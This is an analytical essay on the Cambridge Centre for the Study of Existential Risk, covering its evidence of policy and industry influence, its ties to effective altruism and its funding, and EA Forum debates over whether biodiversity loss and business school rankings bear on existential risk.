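CSER's evidence of influence on companies mostly shows that it had access to them. Belfield spent a month in August and September 2019 at what CSER called "a leading AI company in San Francisco", working on a report with people from several organisations. He also contributed to two reports on when AI researchers should publish or release their work. A month inside a company gives a much better chance of influencing its thinking than a conference does, but CSER did not name the company or describe anything the company did differently.

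The company was probably OpenAI. In April 2020 Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Avin, Belfield and more than fifty others published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which fits CSER's description of the joint report. It describes how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can verify, for instance through independent audits, red teaming, rewards for finding bias or safety problems, and shared records of incidents. Several of these ideas had already appeared in the advice to the EU.

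The report also fits the subject of a two-day workshop that Avin co-led in April 2019 on tools for building trust in AI development. Experts in AI, security and policy reviewed existing methods there and planned research on new ones. Together, the workshop, the month at a company and the joint publication are more convincing evidence of influence than most of CSER's policy work provides, because people from industry helped to write the recommendations, although companies still had to decide whether to follow them.

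Avin also ran AI scenario exercises, which CSER said were meant to explore possible futures and teach participants about the challenges ahead. He had run over a dozen by spring 2019 and over thirty by September, some with people from leading AI labs. The count shows demand for the exercises but not whether they worked, because CSER reported nothing about what participants learned or later did.

CSER's other contacts were less extensive. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin presented at the chip designer Arm in 2018, and Avin contributed to an ethics framework for AI start-ups from Digital Catapult, a government-funded technology centre. CSER hoped to reach start-ups early, "when they are more easily influenced". Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped develop project proposals on AI safety at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together.

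### Can influence be real but hard to trace?

In March 2019, a reader asked in the comments on the UN advice whether CSER could show that its advice had mattered to a panel, or even to one member, and whether it was telling panels things that everyone already agreed on. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that such consultations are "noisy processes", poorly suited to winning support for contested or very specific policies. He thought their main value was in making the centre a trusted source, which gave officials a reason to spend time on more detailed conversations. He admitted that this effect was hard to separate from those of the Cambridge name, the centre's publications, and meetings that would have happened anyway.

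He had some evidence that committees sought further input after receiving a submission. After CSER and CFI sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI in 2017, the committee asked further questions, including about existential risk, and arranged a visit to Cambridge. It had received 223 submissions but made only two other visits, to DeepMind and the BBC. Its final report refers to work by CSER and its partners, including *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This supports his argument about trust, at least in showing that the committee noticed their work.

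Ó hÉigeartaigh's best example of a changed decision began in 2016, when Huw Price, one of the centre's founders, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. Price's one main recommendation was that the government create a standing body to monitor AI and advise on its long-term future. The committee then recommended a standing commission on AI, though it wanted to base it at the Alan Turing Institute, whereas Price had suggested the government's chief scientific adviser. The government later created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which has a similar role. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that he couldn't prove the connection, and other witnesses may have made the same suggestion. Still, Price made a specific proposal before the committee recommended something close to it.

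CSER's usual approach makes examples like this rare. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the submissions he worked on mostly summarised published research and made "sensible, noncontroversial recommendations". This may well be the best way to earn trust, but many other people are likely to recommend the same things, so it is hard to credit one submission when a panel adopts them. Unusual proposals are easier to trace, but the UN panel did not adopt the most unusual ones that CSER helped to write.

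Private meetings also make CSER's influence hard to judge. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned contacts with government that he could not discuss openly, including a series of joint workshops with a department. These may have mattered more than anything in the reports. But if CSER can explain missing evidence by pointing to confidential work, readers can't tell when it had no influence. Statements from officials about what they changed and why would help, but CSER included none in its entries on the EU, the UN or the UK advisory body.

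CSER's claim to have influenced its own university was more modest than its claim about the EU guidelines, and the evidence for it was much stronger. Cambridge had appointed Ellen Quigley to work on responsible investment with its chief financial officer. A report on the university's £3.5 billion of assets then set out the arguments for and against selling its fossil fuel investments, with costed options. When Cambridge decided to divest fully in 2020, CSER claimed only to have contributed to the decision.

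## How close was the centre to effective altruism?

CSER had close personal ties to effective altruism from the start, but the movement supplied only a small part of the centre's known funding. Some people in the movement also doubted that CSER was working on the right problems. Those doubts are clearest in the comments on the May 2019 report, where readers asked what biodiversity and business schools had to do with existential risk.

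### People and events

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came to CSER from FHI, and Haydn Belfield had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In CSER's 2016 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked volunteers from the Cambridge and UK effective altruism community for helping the centre and joining its research discussions. CSER was also in touch with student groups in Cambridge, including one linked to 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice organisation.

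In the same update, Ó hÉigeartaigh apologised for not communicating better with "the global EA community" over the past year, and for missing that year's EA Global, the movement's main conference. He attributed this to the exceptionally heavy workload of setting up the centre's projects. The apology suggests that he thought CSER had a duty to keep the movement informed about its work. But the centre grew quickly that year, so it evidently didn't need close contact with the wider movement to expand.

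FHI was the closest partner. By 2016 the two centres were running workshops and writing reports together, along with the Global Priorities Project, and had started joint discussions with UN departments. The two centres later wrote the advice to the UN panel on digital cooperation, and Catherine Rhodes spoke alongside FHI's Piers Millett at an event in Parliament on pandemics.

CSER's visitors came from a wider range of backgrounds. In May 2019, CSER listed five visitors: the former defence secretary Des Browne, a foreign policy adviser to the Australian prime minister, a political scientist who studied solar geoengineering, the development economist Eva Vivalt, and the writer Émile Torres (then known as Phil Torres). Torres came to write papers with Simon Beard and later became one of the best-known critics of effective altruism. Another visitor, Jaime Sevilla, had a more direct link to the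 movement. According to Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), he was among the junior researchers who had received mentoring or funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent vast suffering in the future.

In October 2019 CSER's staff had a talk introducing effective altruism. The organisers probably expected some of the audience to know little about the movement, which would fit a centre that was hiring zoologists, lawyers and specialists in climate negotiations. The talk doesn't show how many staff already knew the movement, because it may have been mainly for new arrivals, and people who knew the movement well may have come for the discussion.

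CSER continued to look for recruits and an audience on the EA Forum after its periodic reports stopped. The Forum's page on the centre lists a January 2022 advert for a senior researcher on long-term AI risk and an invitation that March to attend CSER's conference for free. In April 2022 Matthijs Maas posted a primer on the centre's recent work.

### Money

Most of the centre's known money from donors close to effective altruism came from Jaan Tallinn or organisations connected to him. He paid for the centre's set-up and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported CSER in funding rounds in late 2019 and early 2021. He also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which supported the centre in 2023. Tallinn's giving has concentrated on existential risk, so this support is weaker evidence of a tie to the wider movement, which also works on global poverty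 and animal welfare.

Templeton's second grant alone was about eight times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $200,000, even without the Isaac Newton Trust's money. Larks, who reviewed AI safety organisations on the Forum each year, put CSER's annual budget at around £750,000 in 2017. At that rate, $200,000 would have paid for two to three months.

Outside funding made CSER less dependent on effective altruism, but it also affected what the centre worked on. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Forum readers that some projects looked indirect because of grant conditions, and that not every organisation could get all its money from funders who shared its focus on existential risk. He also mentioned follow-up work on business schools that CSER might do if it found money that couldn't go to existential risk instead.

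### What did biodiversity have to do with existential risk?

CSER began the policy section of its May 2019 report with the news that Partha Dasgupta would lead a UK government review of biodiversity and economic growth. The Chancellor had announced the review in March, and CSER welcomed it in *Prof. Dasgupta to lead UK Govt Review of the Economics of Biodiversity* (2019) as a response to a "vital, yet neglected, global problem".

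A reader asked what this had to do with existential risk. Belfield replied that biodiversity loss, and the catastrophic changes in ecosystems that go with it, contribute to existential risk, and that the review might influence policy in Britain and abroad. Another reader, whom CSER's staff addressed as John, asked how biodiversity loss could create an existential risk and how large the risk was. He gave several reasons to think it was negligible.

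One argument came from the history of life. John wrote that the Eocene had thousands fewer genera (groups of related species) than today. He estimated that humans had made about 1% of species extinct, and that at current rates it would take at least another 200 years to return to the Eocene's level. Yet the Eocene was warmer than today, and thousands of new species appeared in it. He asked why a similar world would be uninhabitable for humans, who are far more numerous and better able to respond to problems. He dated the Eocene about nine million years too early, but this doesn't affect the argument. A bigger weakness is that CSER also studies the collapse of civilisation, and new species might evolve on a planet where farming can't feed billions of people.

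John also argued that ecosystems under pressure usually decline gradually, which gives people time to notice the damage and correct it. He thought that what people get from nature depends mostly on local ecosystems. When Polynesian settlers wiped out many of Hawaii's species, people elsewhere lost almost none of the benefits they got from their own ecosystems. He expected other regions to learn from a region that got into trouble. This is reasonable for separate local failures, but less so if something like climate change damages many regions at once.

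John's most awkward point for CSER was that a paper Belfield had linked to contradicted him. Kareiva and Carranza had presented the paper, which was about ecosystem collapse, at a CSER conference. In the long passage John quoted, they wrote that losing 90% of species could plausibly be apocalyptic, but that nobody was predicting this. They thought losing as many as half was plausible, but even then they couldn't identify what would end civilisation if the number of species in each place stayed fairly stable, as it often does when species from elsewhere replace the lost ones. They called extinctions "ethical and spiritual losses, but perhaps not an existential risk".

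### How CSER's staff replied

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted much of this. He said CSER had no official position on biodiversity loss, and that he knew of nobody who thought, on current evidence, that it would directly cause an existential risk. His own view, which he described as a non-expert's, was close to Kareiva and Carranza's. He agreed that there was little evidence of sudden ecosystem shifts, and added that a project to review it had struggled to find enough.

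He still thought researchers should pay the subject some attention, because nobody knew the plausible worst case. Climate change, biodiversity loss and rising resource use might make each other worse, and the current rate of change had no precedent in human history. He also cited an official European estimate that failing to stop biodiversity loss could cost the equivalent of 7% of world GDP a year. John replied that the report behind the estimate described it as extremely uncertain, and that inefficient taxes and labour laws also have large economic costs but are not considered existential risks.

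Belfield then explained that by "contributor" he meant a possible risk factor, something that makes other disasters more likely or more damaging. He wrote that environmental change had accompanied many past collapses of societies, although the likelihood and scale of such events remained uncertain. John answered that every serious political and economic problem is a risk factor in this sense, and that the size of the effect was what mattered. He had seen no evidence that biodiversity loss was among the largest risk factors.

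Nobody in the thread estimated that size. On the scientific question, John had the stronger case, because CSER's side gave a reason to investigate but no evidence that the risk was large. Belfield promised further papers on the subject.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that biodiversity was a small part of the centre's work, and pointed to how little space it took up in the report. It did take up few lines, but Dasgupta's appointment was one of eight highlights and the first item on policy, so a reader could easily have thought that biodiversity mattered more to CSER.

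### Did the review take attention from other risks?

John also thought that politicians had only limited attention for existential risk, so an influential economist who directed it towards biodiversity could do harm. Another reader agreed and doubted that careful framing would help. This reader asked whether people concerned with existential risk should work on whatever officials were open to, or insist on the biggest risks.

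Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Dasgupta's role would not use up time that officials might otherwise spend on extinction, because the government had already decided to study biodiversity. The role might even help, by showing that people connected with an existential risk centre were useful and trustworthy on problems that governments already took seriously. Working on such problems also taught researchers how policy is made. He accepted that the field needed "purists", who would at some point have to press governments on a single risk, but he thought most people in it would agree that it was too early to do this for advanced AI.

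He also predicted that Dasgupta would present the subject as in his earlier economic work, without calling biodiversity loss a direct threat to human survival. Dasgupta published the review in February 2021 and treated nature mainly as an asset that economies were running down, which fits the prediction.

Later events count against John's fear that attention was too scarce to share. In November 2023, less than three years after the review came out, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The summit doesn't confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's theory about credibility, because rapid progress in AI is a much more obvious reason for the government's interest than Dasgupta's work on biodiversity.

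### What later evidence adds

Five days after CSER posted its report, IPBES, the UN-backed scientific body on biodiversity, published a global assessment. The IPBES chair, Bob Watson, told Unearthed (2019), Greenpeace's journalism site, that the loss of nature was as important as climate change and would affect food, water and health. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, later warned of "catastrophic impacts on human well-being and severe economic harm" if the loss continued. These statements support treating biodiversity as a serious global problem, as Dasgupta's review did. They don't answer John's question, because harm can be catastrophic in POST's sense without civilisation collapsing.

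Bradshaw and colleagues (2021) went further, writing that humanity was reducing the Earth's ability to support complex life and describing a "steady erosion of the fabric of human civilization".

The opposing case has also developed. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* (Wagner 2026) reported that the EcoResilience Initiative had examined three ways in which ecological breakdown might cause extinction: the failure of critical life systems, a cascading collapse, and the loss of a resource that people need to survive. The group found that none seriously threatened civilisation. Wagner argued that it would take something like a war or an engineered pandemic to destroy 99% of species, and that event would be the greater danger. By then, people would probably also be managing the few species that kept them alive, so a failure would look more like a farming disaster. This is close to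 John's position in 2019, though it still allows ecological damage a small role as a risk factor, the role Belfield had proposed.

### The business school report

Readers also questioned Ellen Quigley's report on business school rankings. Belfield's explanation was that climate change contributes to existential risk, and that teaching sustainability might change how future business leaders behave. One reader replied that this needed four things to be true:

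- Climate change is a fairly large factor in existential risk.
- Making businesses more sustainable is an effective way to tackle it.
- Teaching more sustainability makes business leaders act differently.
- Changing the rankings changes what schools teach.

The reader accepted only the last of these. CSER had some evidence of an effect on the rankings, since the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its method four days after the report came out. This is not evidence for the other steps, and the reader suggested that carbon taxes or campaigns aimed at companies would be more direct.

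Ó hÉigeartaigh gave some background that the report had left out. Quigley had done most of the work in 2018 as a project for Cambridge's business school, before she joined CSER's payroll in January 2019. CSER added its name because the work was good, fitted its remit and could bring useful contacts. She had since moved to other projects, and he acknowledged that some of these were higher priorities for reducing existential risk.

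The reader said this was helpful, but that outsiders couldn't have known it. When a centre lists indirect projects beside direct ones, readers may assume they all matter equally for existential risk. The criticism is fair, because the reports describe a minor joint project in much the same way as a central one. A sentence on why CSER took part would have answered most of the question.

### How the movement's evaluators judged CSER

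Larks compared each organisation's output for the year with its budget, and in the 2017 review likened this to the work of a securities analyst. Larks counted almost nothing except AI-related papers as output. Larks warned that this particularly affected CSER, which did much of its work on other risks and, by Larks's estimate, spent a little under half its budget on AI.

Larks's verdict on CSER for 2017 was lukewarm. Larks had criticised the centre a year earlier for putting no research online in several years, but now noted that it had a page listing at least some. Larks thought Yang Liu, one of the first eight researchers, was working on a valuable topic, decision theory, but found one of his papers unconvincing. Two others didn't mention CSER as an affiliation or funder. Larks described the work of CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American group, as more mainstream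 than the mathematical research of another AI safety organisation, and thought the American group stood out for producing so much on a far smaller budget.

This method left out most of what CSER put in its progress reports. Larks gave no general credit for workshops, because outsiders couldn't judge them, and expected little from policy work until leading AI researchers agreed on what was needed. In a later reply to Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Larks wrote that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

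Sempere's evaluation in June 2021 was harsher and much quicker. He asked how much of CSER's work was valuable from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. After skimming the past research of the people on its website, he classed about five as aligned with that view, about four as uncertain and around 14 as "unaligned or unproductive". He also counted six support staff.

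Sempere approved of fewer than a quarter of the researchers. He thought the centre had a small group of strong people, but too many whose work he did not expect to be valuable. It is hard to give this judgement much weight, because he labelled the section an "unmitigated inside view" and people who commented on it called it "almost unfairly subjective". His largest group also combines two faults, so a productive researcher on a subject he didn't value would count the same as one who produced nothing.

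Sempere listed the December 2020 progress report among his three sources, rare evidence that an evaluator used the series. But he did the sorting from staff pages and past research, and he didn't discuss anything from the report in his short verdict. FHI fared better, even though he complained that it had no annual review for him to work from. He began with a strong expectation that its staff were committed longtermists doing thoughtful work, and little that he read changed his mind. A shared outlook seems to have mattered more to him than regular reporting.

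His view of CSER also affected how he judged the APPG for Future Generations. He was fairly positive about the group and noted that it had persuaded the House of Lords to set up a committee on risk. But he was "hesitant about its closeness to CSER" and would have preferred most of its advisers to come from FHI.

### Criticism from inside the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, which questioned the outlook that Sempere had used as his standard. Both appear in CSER's reports and had helped write the advice to the UN panel. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combined longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being, and transhumanism, which favours using technology to transform human beings.

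Few people hold this set of views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it a poor basis for deciding which risks everyone should face. They wanted researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from any one theory of why extinction would be bad. They also wanted the field to include a wider range of people and make decisions more democratically.

On the EA Forum, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had worried that she and Kemp would lose funding if they criticised leading figures in the movement. CSER's main grants came from outside the movement, so it had less to lose than a centre that relied on the movement's donors. However, Kemp and Cremer were writing for themselves. Like Belfield's comments on biodiversity, their argument did not represent a common position at CSER.
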